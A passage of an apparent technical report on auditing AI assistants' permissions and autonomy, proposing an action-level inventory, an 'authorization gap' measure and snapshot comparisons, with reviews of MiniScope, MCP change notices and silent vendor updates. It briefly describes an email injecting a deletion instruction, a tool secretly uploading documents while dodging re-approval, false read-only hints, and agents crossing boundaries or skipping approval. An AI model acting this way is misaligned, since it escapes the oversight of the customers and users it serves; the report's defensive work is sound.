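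Filieri and colleagues, who work at AWS, tested the tool on ten small applications, and its policies were sufficient to run nine of them. In a larger chatbot application, they were sufficient for 11 of 12 components. The policies granted about 60% fewer permissions than those written by expert developers. They still gave programs deliberately broad access to files and databases, because the tool cannot yet work out the names of these from the code.

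The tool also records the line of code that makes each permission necessary, so a reviewer can see the technical reason a program has the right to edit calendars. But somebody still has to decide whether the program should edit calendars at all.

### The PrivLess study

Yeboah-Duako and Datta used PrivLess to measure excess permissions in published software. In October 2025 they searched GitHub for projects labeled "serverless" and kept those with at least ten stars. After removing projects they couldn't analyze, they had 789 AWS applications containing 1,293 functions.

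Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions, and PrivLess classified 1,896 of them as necessary, a potential reduction of 99.65%. On average, each application had 683.37 permissions and needed 2.40. The medians were 9 and 1.

| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Potential reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wildcards in their permissions | 184 | 2,877.62 | 98.69% |
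| Without such wildcards | 605 | 14.72 | 61.78% |
| One policy for all functions | 699 | 738.89 | 73.97% |
| A separate policy for each function | 52 | 23.23 | 41.35% |

Wildcards explain most of the total. The 184 applications that used them held about 98% of all the permissions in the study, so the headline figure reflects those applications far more than the other 605. PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, just under half.

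Some of the excess permissions were dangerous. In 93 applications, developers had granted permissions that an attacker could use to gain further access, but only 19 of those applications needed them. Twelve applications could disable or delete security records, though none needed to.

The amount of excess also depends on whether permissions are counted for the whole application or for each function. One application in the study, a template for beginners, has five functions that create, list, get, update and delete database records. Its single policy gives all five functions the same six permissions. The application as a whole uses five of the six, or 83%. But each function needs only one, so only five of the 30 permissions held by individual functions (17%) are necessary. A reviewer who looked only at the application as a whole would not notice that the function for listing records can also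 delete them.

The study mixes these two ways of counting. In a photo-management application, 18 functions each held 29 permissions, or 522 in total. PrivLess removed seven permissions from each function, leaving the same 22 in all of them, or 396 in total. That is a 24% reduction, but the study reports 95.8% because it compares 522 with 22. If it counts all 789 applications this way, the 99.65% figure is also too high, although the difference between applications with and without wildcards is too large for this error to explain.

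The researchers also checked whether applications still worked with the smaller policies. They chose five applications with 64 functions and reported results for 31, first in a simulated version of AWS and then on AWS itself. They counted a function as preserved if it behaved the same under both policies, which includes failing under both. By this measure, 29 functions passed in the simulation and 21 on AWS, but only 15 of those 21 actually worked. Deployment problems prevented testing of most of the remaining functions on AWS. The researchers traced one failure to PrivLess, which had missed a call through outside software. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but a company would want to test its own applications before relying on them.

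Public projects may also differ from the systems that companies run privately. Some are templates or demonstrations whose authors had little reason to restrict access, and a company with a security team may be stricter. But developers copy templates, so a wildcard permission that was harmless in a demonstration can end up in a product.

### Letting unused access expire

IAM Access Analyzer reports unused roles, passwords, access keys and permissions, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. Removing them is up to the administrator, as AWS explained when it introduced these reports. By default, access counts as unused after 90 days, but customers can specify a different number of days, according to AWS's *UnusedAccessConfiguration*. The period is fixed at 90 days in Security Hub, a service that gathers security findings in one place, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access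 findings in Security Hub*.

Since Android 11, if a user hasn't used an app for a few months, the system automatically withdraws the sensitive permissions the user had granted it. Users can exempt an app, and an app that has lost a permission can ask for it again. But the rule doesn't take into account whether the app uses the permission. The login-code app that silently gained the right to send texts would keep that right as long as its user kept logging in to the bank, even if the app never sent a text.

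Removing a permission by mistake does little harm on a phone, because the user is usually holding the phone when the app asks again. The room-booking program runs its export at night, when nobody is watching. If its permission has expired, AWS refuses the request, and the accounting department may not notice until January. Losing the permission to restore a backup is worse. A company hopes never to use that permission, so it looks dormant for years, and the company would discover it was missing during an emergency.

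Kazdagli and colleagues suggest tolerating a small share of dormant permissions, such as 15%, because administrators would struggle to maintain individual policies that block every user from every data store they have not used. That seems sensible for permission to read ordinary files, but a percentage is a poor guide when one of the remaining permissions lets a user delete a database.

It is safer to combine the evidence from the logs and the code. The administrator of the room-booking program could remove the permissions that appear in neither, ideally the 33 surplus ones, and ask the program's owner about the rest. A 13-month log would also include the export. Microsoft's 2023 report recommends granting dangerous permissions that a program rarely needs on demand and for a limited time. This works only if somebody is available to approve the request, so the company would have to schedule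 the approval for a job that runs on New Year's Eve.

Expiry also helps against silent escalation, because a feature that needs an expired permission again has to obtain a new grant. If a person decides whether to grant it, that decision leaves a dated record.

### What usage shows about an assistant

Suppose the calendar assistant only proposes new times but already has permission to edit calendars. After 90 days, the log shows thousands of reads and no edits. The unused permission is an early warning that the vendor could start moving meetings at any time. If the administrator removes that permission, a later version that tries to move meetings will fail until somebody grants it again.

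This check requires the assistant to have its own identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports a survey in which 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. If an assistant uses the identity of an employee who moves meetings by hand every day, the right to edit will appear as used even if the assistant has never used it. Sharing one identity among several features can also hide access that some of them never use, as it did for the five functions in the database template.

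Once the assistant starts moving meetings after a user clicks to approve, the warning disappears, because the right to edit is now in regular use. Suppose users approve 200 moves a month, and the vendor then changes the default so that the assistant makes the same 200 moves without a click. Neither the permissions granted nor the permissions used would change. A policy derived from either the logs or the code would include the right to edit both before and after the change.

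The share of its permissions that an assistant uses can rise as supervision declines. An assistant that works through the night will probably use more of its permissions than one that waits for clicks, which narrows the gap between access granted and access used and makes the assistant look better in a least-privilege review. An assistant that uses all its permissions over 90 days may still hold more access than a particular task requires. Use of a permission also isn't evidence of approval, since a request log normally records which identity acted and when, but not whether a person agreed first.

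## Making an inventory of what each feature can do without asking

Permissions and request logs don't show whether the calendar assistant asks before it moves a meeting, so a customer who wants to notice when it stops asking needs an inventory that records this. The format proposed below is not an established standard. It has a row for each action of each feature and combines details that security guides and research papers usually treat separately.

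### Why each row describes an action

One row per product would be too coarse, because a product can ask for approval before some actions and not others. Listing each named agent separately would make the inventory depend on the vendor's names. After Microsoft renamed its calendar agent, for example, an administrator who searched an inventory for the old name would no longer have found the agent.

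Permissions are also too broad. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who only wants to send $100 to Bob, when the usual kind of permission lets the agent make transfers in general. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels. In the calendar example, these would cover whether the assistant can see the tool for moving meetings, whether the current step needs that tool, which meeting the assistant moves and to what time, how much of the calendar the model can read, and how much of this authority the assistant can pass on to another agent.

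A workable row in the inventory covers all calls that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource, with the same trigger and the same degree of approval. A separate row for every meeting would make the inventory too long for an assistant that moves 200 meetings a month. An assistant that moves meetings both after a click and under a standing instruction gets two rows, even if it uses the same tool for both.

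### Three rows for a calendar assistant

Here are three rows for an invented assistant, printed as columns to fit the page:

| Field | Suggest a time | Move after a click | Move under a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read | The user's calendar, colleagues' free times | The same | The same |
| Action | Show a free time | Change a meeting's time | Change a meeting's time |
| Resources reached | None changed | The chosen meeting, on every attendee's calendar | Any one-to-one meeting that clashes, on both calendars |
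| Tool and credential used | Slot finder; the user's account, with write access | Slot finder and meeting editor; the same account | The same |
| Trigger | The user opens a clash | The user clicks "Move" | A clash appears, at any hour |
| Approval required | Suggest only | Approve each | Approve a rule |
| Notice given | The suggestion itself | Result on screen; update to attendees | Notification to the user; update to the attendee |
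| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | The user can move it back, but attendees may have changed their plans | The same, but the user may not notice for hours |
| Default state | On | On | Off until the user writes a rule |
| Authorization record | Administrator's approval, March 3 | Administrator's approval, March 3, and a log of clicks | Administrator's approval, March 3, and the user's rule, March 20 |

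All three rows have the same write permission. The first doesn't need it, but a vendor may request one set of permissions for the whole assistant. An administrator who looked only at the credential would see no difference between the rows.

The entry for resources should be specific. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on instructions that left out details such as the target of an action. The agents mostly guessed instead of failing, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Cues about how much damage an action could do barely made them less likely to act. If the entry is only "the user's meetings", a reviewer should assume the assistant can change any meeting its credential can reach.

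A reviewer should also record what enforces the approval. A developer can write software that blocks the meeting editor until the user clicks, or can instruct the model to ask first, which the model might not do. AWS lists relying on the agent's own judgment, with no independent check, as a common mistake. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited let developers limit which tools an agent has, but did not check by default whether each call was authorized. Even if the assistant usually asks, a customer therefore shouldn't assume that a check exists.

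A review should consider approval and reversibility together. AWS recommends human checkpoints for high-risk operations that change data, and warns against skipping them to save time when an action is hard or impossible to undo. A rescheduled meeting is easy to move back to its original time an hour later, but doing so is of little use if the attendee has already booked a train.

### The order of the approval field

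The approval field has five possible values, from least to most autonomous:

1. **Suggest only.** The software proposes an action, and a person carries it out.
2. **Approve each.** The software acts after a person approves that particular action.
3. **Approve a rule.** A person approves a standing instruction, and the software acts whenever it applies.
4. **Notify afterwards.** The software acts without anyone's approval and then tells the user.
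5. **No notice.** The software acts without approval and doesn't tell the user.

An action has escalated silently if it moves down this list without approval from someone entitled to give it, even if every other field is unchanged.

The inventory counts only a person's approval, but the reviewer can note an automated check beside the value. For a Claude Code user who deliberately switched from Manual to auto mode, the actions that the classifier now checks moved from "approve each" to "approve a rule". For a user who did nothing when Anthropic changed the default, the same actions moved to "notify afterwards" or "no notice".

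Some products announce an action and carry it out unless the user objects in time. This behavior belongs between the third and fourth values because the user has a chance to stop the action but has not approved it.

The order combines approval and notice, which don't always change together. A user might approve a rule but never be told when the software applies it. The inventory therefore also records notice in its own field, which should cover everyone the action affects. When Outlook automatically reschedules a meeting, for example, the organizer learns that Copilot moved it, but the attendee does not.

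### The authorization gap

The inventory makes it possible to define a counterpart to the permissions gap in cloud systems:

*authorization gap = actions now possible − actions covered by an authorization record*

An "action" means a whole row, including its trigger and degree of approval. A record covers a row if someone entitled to authorize the action agreed to it, the resources and trigger fall within what that person agreed to, and the software asks for approval at least as often as they expected. So a record that allows moves under a rule also covers the same moves after a click, but the reverse is not true.

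In the example, records cover all three rows, so there is no gap. Suppose an update on June 1 makes the user's rule apply to group meetings too. There are now four possible actions, but the rule the user set on March 20 concerned only one-to-one meetings, so the gap is one row, the automatic moving of group meetings. The assistant's permissions haven't changed, since it could already edit group meetings after a click.

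The customer can close the gap by turning off the new behavior, or by having the right person approve it and recording the decision. For group meetings, that person may be the administrator, because a rule approved by one employee would affect many colleagues' calendars.

The gap is more useful as a list than as a number. One unauthorized action that deletes meetings may be worse than two that only add reminders. A reviewer could start with the actions that are hardest to reverse. An empty gap doesn't show an assistant is safe, because people can authorize reckless actions. The gap will also look smaller than it is if the reviewer overlooks an unauthorized action.

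### Reading autonomy from code

A reviewer with a product's source code can find some of its possible actions there. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the software that passes information between the AI model, its tools and the user. Because they don't run the agent, it can't do damage during the assessment, and reviewers could compare many agents or versions cheaply.

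The method has two dimensions. *Impact* is what the agent can do and where it can do it. *Oversight* is how developers and users can monitor and direct it. As a demonstration, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They rated five attributes at three levels each:

| Dimension | Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at highest level | Agreement between raters |
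|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Impact | Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Oversight | Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the agents' interaction | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Oversight | Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
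| Oversight | Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The last column shows Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.64 across all attributes.

Much of the scoring consists of looking up settings. AutoGen's "human_input_mode" setting, for example, has three values. With "always", an agent asks for human input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it reaches a stopping condition and then consults the user. With "never", it doesn't wait for human input. If the calendar assistant used this setting for its click, a change from "always" to "never" would be visible in the code, but a comparison of permissions would miss it because the assistant's permissions would stay the same.

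The setting can still mislead a reviewer. Even when it is set to "always", an agent may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application may also combine one agent that consults the user with several that work without asking, so the reviewer has to trace which agent performs the action. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that looking only for a human in the loop may not be enough.

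The raters agreed least about actions, which an inventory needs to establish first. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the possible actions harder to find. The scores also describe whole applications, but there is good reason to score each action separately. The researchers ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

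They also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that confines an agent's code to a protected environment. A change to a framework's defaults could therefore alter many products at once, including those whose developers changed nothing.

Code inspection can't show how an agent responds to a user in real time, or unexpected behavior that appears only in a complex environment. It may also miss the effect of outside data and services, including settings stored on the vendor's servers. Such a setting could make the same code require approval from one customer but not another. Ten applications, half of which the researchers chose for their popularity, are too few to show how much autonomy agents usually have.

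### Finding the permissions an action needs

The feature in the first row of the example has write access it doesn't need. To find such excess, a reviewer has to know the smallest set of permissions the feature needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates this set for agents that connect to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar.

These services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program access a user's account on another without the password. The user grants the program one or more *scopes*, each of which allows a set of operations. MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, where one scope ranks above another if it allows all of the other's operations and more.

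Scope names are a poor guide to this hierarchy. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but the public events scope allows more operations. The hierarchy is also based only on operations and ignores which events they apply to. MiniScope therefore treats the scope for reading public events as equivalent to the one for reading events on calendars the user owns, although a user would probably care about the difference.

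Choosing scopes is also hard because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Suppose a task needs two operations. The first is available through scope A, which allows 5 operations, or scope B, which allows 6. The second is available only through B. If a program picks the narrowest scope for each operation, it will request both A and B, but B alone would be enough.

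MiniScope avoids this by solving an optimization problem for the whole task:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{v \text{ allows } i} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every operation } i$$

Here *x<sub>v</sub>* is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. In the example, the total cost is 6 for B alone and 11 for A and B together, so MiniScope selects B.

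During use, MiniScope sits between the agent and the services:

1. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan for the user's task.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes for the plan, taking into account what the user has already granted.
3. If the agent needs more, the user can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes and blocks any that fall outside them. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

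In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask the user for full access to Gmail. The user refuses, and the task stops. The calculation alone wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because it finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which included the deletion. The user's refusal prevented it, but the user might have approved the request out of habit.

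Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, with requests written by a language model, and found that it added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they gave language models the same plans and asked them to choose the scopes, commercial models from 2025 found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models in 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

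The researchers also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested scopes that allowed 12 operations, when 5 would have been enough. It could have changed and deleted events, although ChatGPT's interface described it as read-only. A customer's assistant would have only read the calendar but already had permission to edit it, as in the first row of the example. The vendors may have changed these connectors since 2025.

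There isn't always a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique. Suppose one sufficient scope also lets an assistant read colleagues' calendars, and another also lets it edit the user's own. Neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide whether the risk to privacy or the risk of unwanted edits matters more. MiniScope's formula for comparing scopes would decide by counting operations, which gives deleting an event the same weight as listing one.

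### Whether agents can judge their own permissions

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out which permissions an agent needs. For each of 120 realistic command-line tasks, a model had to specify which files the agent should be able to read, change or run. The researchers compared its answers with human-reviewed labels and ran tests to see whether the task would succeed and whether attacks would too.

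Leading models often left out permissions that a task required and granted access it didn't need, including to sensitive files. More reasoning didn't help. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, whether that was granting too much access or too little.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then checked whether the task justified each item and whether the item was sensitive. For models that tended to grant too little, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested. A vendor could use this method to draft an inventory, but the findings are a reason for a person to check the draft.

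Another way to check is to remove a permission and see what breaks. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the rules that developers write for coding agents. It withholds a permission that a rule requests, lets the agent attempt the task, and runs tests on the resulting program. If the program passes, the task didn't need the permission. Similarly, a customer could withdraw the calendar assistant's write access and ask it to suggest a time. If it still can, the first row doesn't need write access.

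None of these methods distinguishes moving an event after a click from moving it under a standing instruction. Both actions need the same scope, and MiniScope would allow either once the user had chosen "always allow" for editing events.

### What agent registers list

Many organizations already have some form of agent inventory. Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing AI agents, includes a register that Microsoft describes as a unified inventory of all the agents operating in an organization. But Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) reported in September that four of Microsoft's administration tools covered different sets of agents, and that no two of their totals matched.

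Microsoft defines an agent as an AI-powered entity that performs tasks or interactions "autonomously or semi-autonomously" using instructions, data and tools. This definition is broad enough to include software that only proposes an action, so an entry in the register doesn't show whether the software is an assistant or an agent in the sense used here.

According to Pozin and Baroudi (2026), in *What's New in Agent 365*, the register holds each agent's name, publisher, owner, permissions, tools and usage, among other details. A footnote adds that some agents may have only some of these. *Understand agent details in Microsoft 365 admin center*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, describes the page for a single agent. Compared with the proposed row, it covers access much better than autonomy:

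| Field of the row | What Microsoft's page for an agent shows |
|---|---|
| Data read | Types of content and sources, for some agents |
| Action and tool | A list of tools, for some agents |
| Resources reached | Permissions, which may be broad |
| Credential used | The agent's identity, and whether a permission requires a signed-in user |
| Trigger | No field |
| Approval required | No field |
| Notice given | No field |
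| Reversibility | No field |
| Default state | Who has the agent installed and who may install it |
| Authorization record | No field for approval of individual actions |

An agent with "application permissions" can act when no user is signed in, so an administrator who finds such a permission for changing calendars on the page should find out what triggers the agent. The page also shows the agent's instructions, which might include asking before certain actions, but the model may not follow them.

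Credentials are now easier to trace for agents that customers build themselves. On March 18, 2026, Microsoft began creating a separate identity for each new agent made in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Organizations could opt out, but Simform reports that this option ended in July. According to Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities*, administrators can review the agents' permissions and sign-ins, but older agents may still lack such an identity.

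The usage figures depend heavily on users starting a conversation. Microsoft counts a user as active if they send an agent a prompt and receive a response, and counts a session as a back-and-forth exchange between user and agent. It measures an agent's running time from the start of a user's request to its completion. Suppose that employees used to ask the calendar assistant to move each meeting, and that it now moves them overnight by itself. Its counts of active users and sessions would fall as it became more autonomous, and an administrator might conclude that employees had stopped using it. Microsoft (2026) introduced another usage report in November, which breaks down activity by user, agent and publisher, but the release notes don't mention triggers or approvals.

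### Features built into a product

A register of agents may omit a feature that is simply part of a mail or calendar program. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what counts as an agent. One page describes Researcher, a tool in Copilot, as an "experience" that coexists with agents, while the guide to the agent overview counts it as an agent.

The April notice about Outlook's calendar actions doesn't say whether they are listed in the register. It refers administrators to their existing agent policies, so the actions may be listed, but a policy can also apply to an unlisted feature. Automatic rescheduling is even less likely to be listed, because users turn it on inside a calendar event without installing an agent. An administrator should search for both and add whatever is missing by hand.

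Built-in features can also bypass administrator approval, which is a useful check. When a company's developers update an agent they have published through the register, Microsoft holds the new version until an administrator approves it, which creates a dated record. Users keep the old version in the meantime. Outlook's calendar actions required no such approval from organizations that already allowed agents.

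Microsoft also releases Copilot features gradually within an organization, so two colleagues may have different versions of the assistant on the same day. An administrator who tests only one account could miss a new action. Each row of the inventory should include the date of the last check and the group of users it applies to.

### What only the vendor can see

A customer can see the permissions it has granted, its own settings, the notices it has received and whatever logs the product provides. It can also create a scheduling conflict in a test calendar and watch what the assistant does. This is often enough to fill in the data, credential, notice and default fields, and to find some of the triggers.

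When a product runs on the vendor's servers, normally only the vendor can see the orchestration code. The vendor knows which actions developers have built but not yet switched on, what the software counts as a clash, whether a program or only the model enforces the approval, and which default applies to which customers. A test can show that the assistant asked for approval ten times, but not that it will always ask.

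A customer can ask the vendor to fill in these fields for each action and report any changes. Until the vendor answers, the customer should enter "unknown" in the approval field and assume the software may take the action without notice. Leaving the action out would make the authorization gap look smaller only because the customer lacked information.

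## Comparing product versions to find new autonomy

An inventory describes what an assistant could do on one day. An administrator needs inventories from two dates, and a way to compare them, to find out that the assistant has stopped asking for approval before it moves meetings. The procedure extends the Android monitor's comparison of permissions to triggers and approvals.

1. Take a snapshot of the inventory. Save it with the date, the product version, the name of the test account and copies of the evidence. A link to a notice isn't enough, because the vendor may edit the notice later, as Microsoft did.
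2. Take another snapshot after every release, notice or settings change, and about once a month regardless, because some changes come without an announcement.
3. Match the rows. Two rows belong together if they describe the same operation on the same kind of resource, even if the vendor has renamed the feature.
4. Classify each difference as narrower, wider or unclear. A change from "approve each" to "notify afterwards", for example, is wider.
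5. Check the changed rows against the authorization record. If nobody entitled to approve a row has approved it in its new form, raise an alarm.

In pseudocode:

```
for each row in new_snapshot:
    old_row = row in old_snapshot with the same action and kind of
              resource, and the most similar trigger
    changes = classify(old_row, row)      # no old_row: a new action

    if changes is empty and row has no open alarm:
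        go to the next row
    if row.approval is unknown:
        test the feature; if still unknown, assume "no notice"
    if an authorization record covers row:
        log the changes and close any alarm
    else:
        open an alarm that lists the changes

for each row in old_snapshot without a match:
    log it as withdrawn or renamed
save new_snapshot
```

An alarm has to stay open until somebody deals with it, because the next comparison would not show the unauthorized change once both snapshots contained it. Checking against the record of approvals also catches gradual growth. Suppose an assistant moves one-to-one meetings in May, meetings of three people in June and any meeting in July. Each month's difference is small, but the administrator's approval still covers only one-to-one meetings.

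### The calendar assistant in two snapshots

Suppose an administrator took snapshots of the calendar assistant on July 1 and August 1, and the vendor changed a default in between. The row for moving one-to-one meetings now looks like this:

| Field | July 1 | August 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Read and write the calendar | Read and write the calendar | None |
| Tool | Meeting editor | Meeting editor | None |
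| Resources reached | The meeting the user chose | Any one-to-one meeting that clashes | Wider |
| Trigger | The user clicks "Move" | A clash appears, at any hour | Wider |
| Approval required | Approve each | Notify afterwards | Wider |
| Authorization record | Administrator's approval of moves after a click, March 3 | The same | Doesn't cover the new row |

An administrator who compares only permissions will find no difference, because both versions have "read and write" access. Comparing autonomy shows that three fields have widened and that no approval on record covers the change, which triggers an alarm. A useful alarm would read: "The product now moves one-to-one meetings whenever they clash. Previously, it moved them only after a click. The approval from March 3 covers only moves made after a click."

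The alarm applies to employees who never wrote a rule letting the assistant move clashing one-to-one meetings, but not to an employee who authorized these moves with a rule in March. The administrator could turn off the new default, which would leave that employee's rule in place, or approve the default for the whole organization and record the date.

### What each kind of evidence misses

An administrator can fill in a snapshot from several sources, and each of them has gaps:

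| Evidence | What a comparison can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App manifest | A new permission the app may request | Whether the app still asks before it uses an old one |
| OAuth scopes | New access to the account | New uses of access the owner already granted |
| Tool list and descriptions | New tools, new options, new wording | When the assistant calls a tool, and changes in the code behind it |
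| Default settings | What happens to users who chose nothing | Changes in what a setting means |
| Policy files | Rules the customer added or removed | A new built-in default for anything the file leaves out |
| Release notes | Changes the vendor listed | Omissions, and which users have the change so far |
| Administrator notices | Planned changes and their dates | Later edits, and actions the notice doesn't mention |

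Comparing scopes can miss even a change from reading to writing. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new actions, including write actions, for apps that ChatGPT customers had already connected. Some of the new actions involved updated scopes, which administrators might have to reauthorize. The others presumably worked with scopes customers had already granted, so comparing scopes would not have revealed them. OpenAI posted the announcement the day after the rollout.

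Release notes can also leave out all early-access features. Microsoft lists only generally available features in its Copilot release notes, so an administrator who relied on them would not have learned about the calendar agent that early-access customers received in April.

Settings are easier to compare if a vendor separates access from approval. ChatGPT administrators separately control who can use an app, what it can do and when ChatGPT asks before acting, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. But the names of the approval choices have changed. In June 2026, OpenAI offered "Always ask", "Any changes" and "Important actions", with the last as the default. The current choices include "Always ask", "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions". An administrator comparing the two lists has to decide whether "Important actions" has become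 "Allow low-risk actions". The two seem close, but OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk. If it reclassified moving a meeting as low-risk, ChatGPT could stop asking before it moves one, even though the customer's setting stayed the same.

### How tools announce changes

Many assistants reach calendars, files and databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server offers tools that a client, such as an assistant, can call. Each tool has a name, a description and an *input schema*, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts, such as a meeting and its new time.

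Under the revision of July 28, 2026, a client learns about changes as follows:

1. It opens a stream to the server and requests notices about changes to the tool list.
2. The server confirms which notices it will send.
3. When the list changes, the server sends a notice.
4. The client fetches the new list.

Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send these notices to clients that haven't requested them, and a client that loses its connection has to subscribe again. Even for subscribed clients, the protocol only recommends that servers send the notice. The July revision partly fixes this. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers must include a lifetime with each tool list, so a client that missed a notice can still tell when its copy is out of date.

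A tool's definition has no version number, so the client needs a saved copy of the earlier definition to work out what changed. The protocol also does not require the client to ask the user for approval again.

An update can give an agent more authority even if it is *compatible*, meaning that every old request still works. Programmers usually consider compatible updates safe, but *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why compatibility is the wrong test for authority. Desktop Commander is a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Old requests still worked, but another shell may interpret the same text differently, so a user who had restricted commands with one shell in mind no longer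 knew what the agent could run.

Ameur and colleagues therefore compare what the two versions accept. Their program lets an update through without a question only if

$$\text{values the new version accepts} \subseteq \text{values the approved version accepts}$$

for every argument. A new argument normally fails this test, because the approved version accepted no value for it. So does a changed default, since leaving the argument out now has a different effect. If the arguments depend on one another, the program doesn't try to decide and asks the user. Suppose a tool that required either a file's ID or its path now requires neither. Each could already be missing on its own, but now both can be missing at once.

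They also examined eight MCP products in September 2026, including software development kits. They could determine the behavior of six, and none of those asked for approval again when an approved tool began to accept more input. VS Code, a code editor, ties approval to a tool's name, so the approval still applies if the tool changes but keeps its name. One security scanner checked only tool descriptions and missed a tool that had gained a new argument.

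ChatGPT, which was not in the survey, is stricter for organizations. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator first approves a server, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs, and doesn't apply later changes until an administrator reviews them. New actions start switched off, and ChatGPT shows changes to existing ones side by side with the old version or as marked edits. This is close to the procedure above, but administrators have to remember to check, because OpenAI doesn't proactively notify them when an app needs review.

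### Proposals for fixed versions and renewed approval

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examines the public MCP registry, a catalog of 21,643 servers. The registry lists each server's description, software packages and internet address but not its tool definitions, so readers can't tell from it whether a tool has changed. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description, destination or similar detail while keeping the same identifier.

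Most of these servers had rewritten a description, which may be insignificant. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but a customer can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that the registry record versions of tool definitions, publish the differences in machine-readable form, and ask for consent again when a server changes host.

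*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes tying approval to a tool's exact definition. In its example, a wallpaper tool begins to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload them, while its version number stays at 1.0 to avoid a new approval. The provider would have to sign each version of the tool's definition, and the client would ask for approval again for every new version. This would catch a changed definition, but the wallpaper tool's provider could evade it by changing only the code.

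The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a digest of each tool, a short code that changes whenever the tool's definition does. It was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July revision's list of changes doesn't mention it. The developers of MCP Hangar, a program for controlling MCP servers, decided to build it anyway. In their design, an administrator must approve or reject each new digest. They considered accepting the first digest automatically but decided this was a security risk.

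MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) suggests sorting updates by how much they disrupt the user. If an update adds tools or arguments without breaking old requests, the model would mention the new capabilities at a natural pause. The user would hear about the change, but as an offer of new features. Desktop Commander's choice of shell would fall into this category.

The protocol also lets servers describe a tool's risk with hints, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. If a server provides no hints, the client should assume the highest risk. A March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a client might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it as read-only. A snapshot should include the hints, because a server could remove a request for the user's approval by relabeling an unchanged tool as read-only. The post also warns that an untrusted server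 can provide false hints.

None of these proposals would catch the calendar assistant's change. The meeting editor tool takes the same inputs, a meeting and a new time, whether or not a user clicked first. Its definition and digest stay the same because the assistant determines whether to call it without a click.

### Changes on the vendor's servers

A vendor can change an assistant that runs on its servers without sending anything to the customer's devices. The vendor could replace the model, reword the model's instructions or switch on code shipped months earlier. The version number on the user's screen may stay the same.

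*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and isn't publicly disclosed. This includes an undisclosed change to a safety classifier, even if the model stays the same. Because the definition depends on disclosure, it wouldn't cover a new default that the vendor announced but no customer authorized.

Outsiders find such changes hard to prove. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave Anthropic's models the same programming tasks on two days. Sonnet 4 passed every test on a database task on the first day but failed one on the second. The paper treats this as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure, but it might also have been chance, since a model can answer the same request differently each time.

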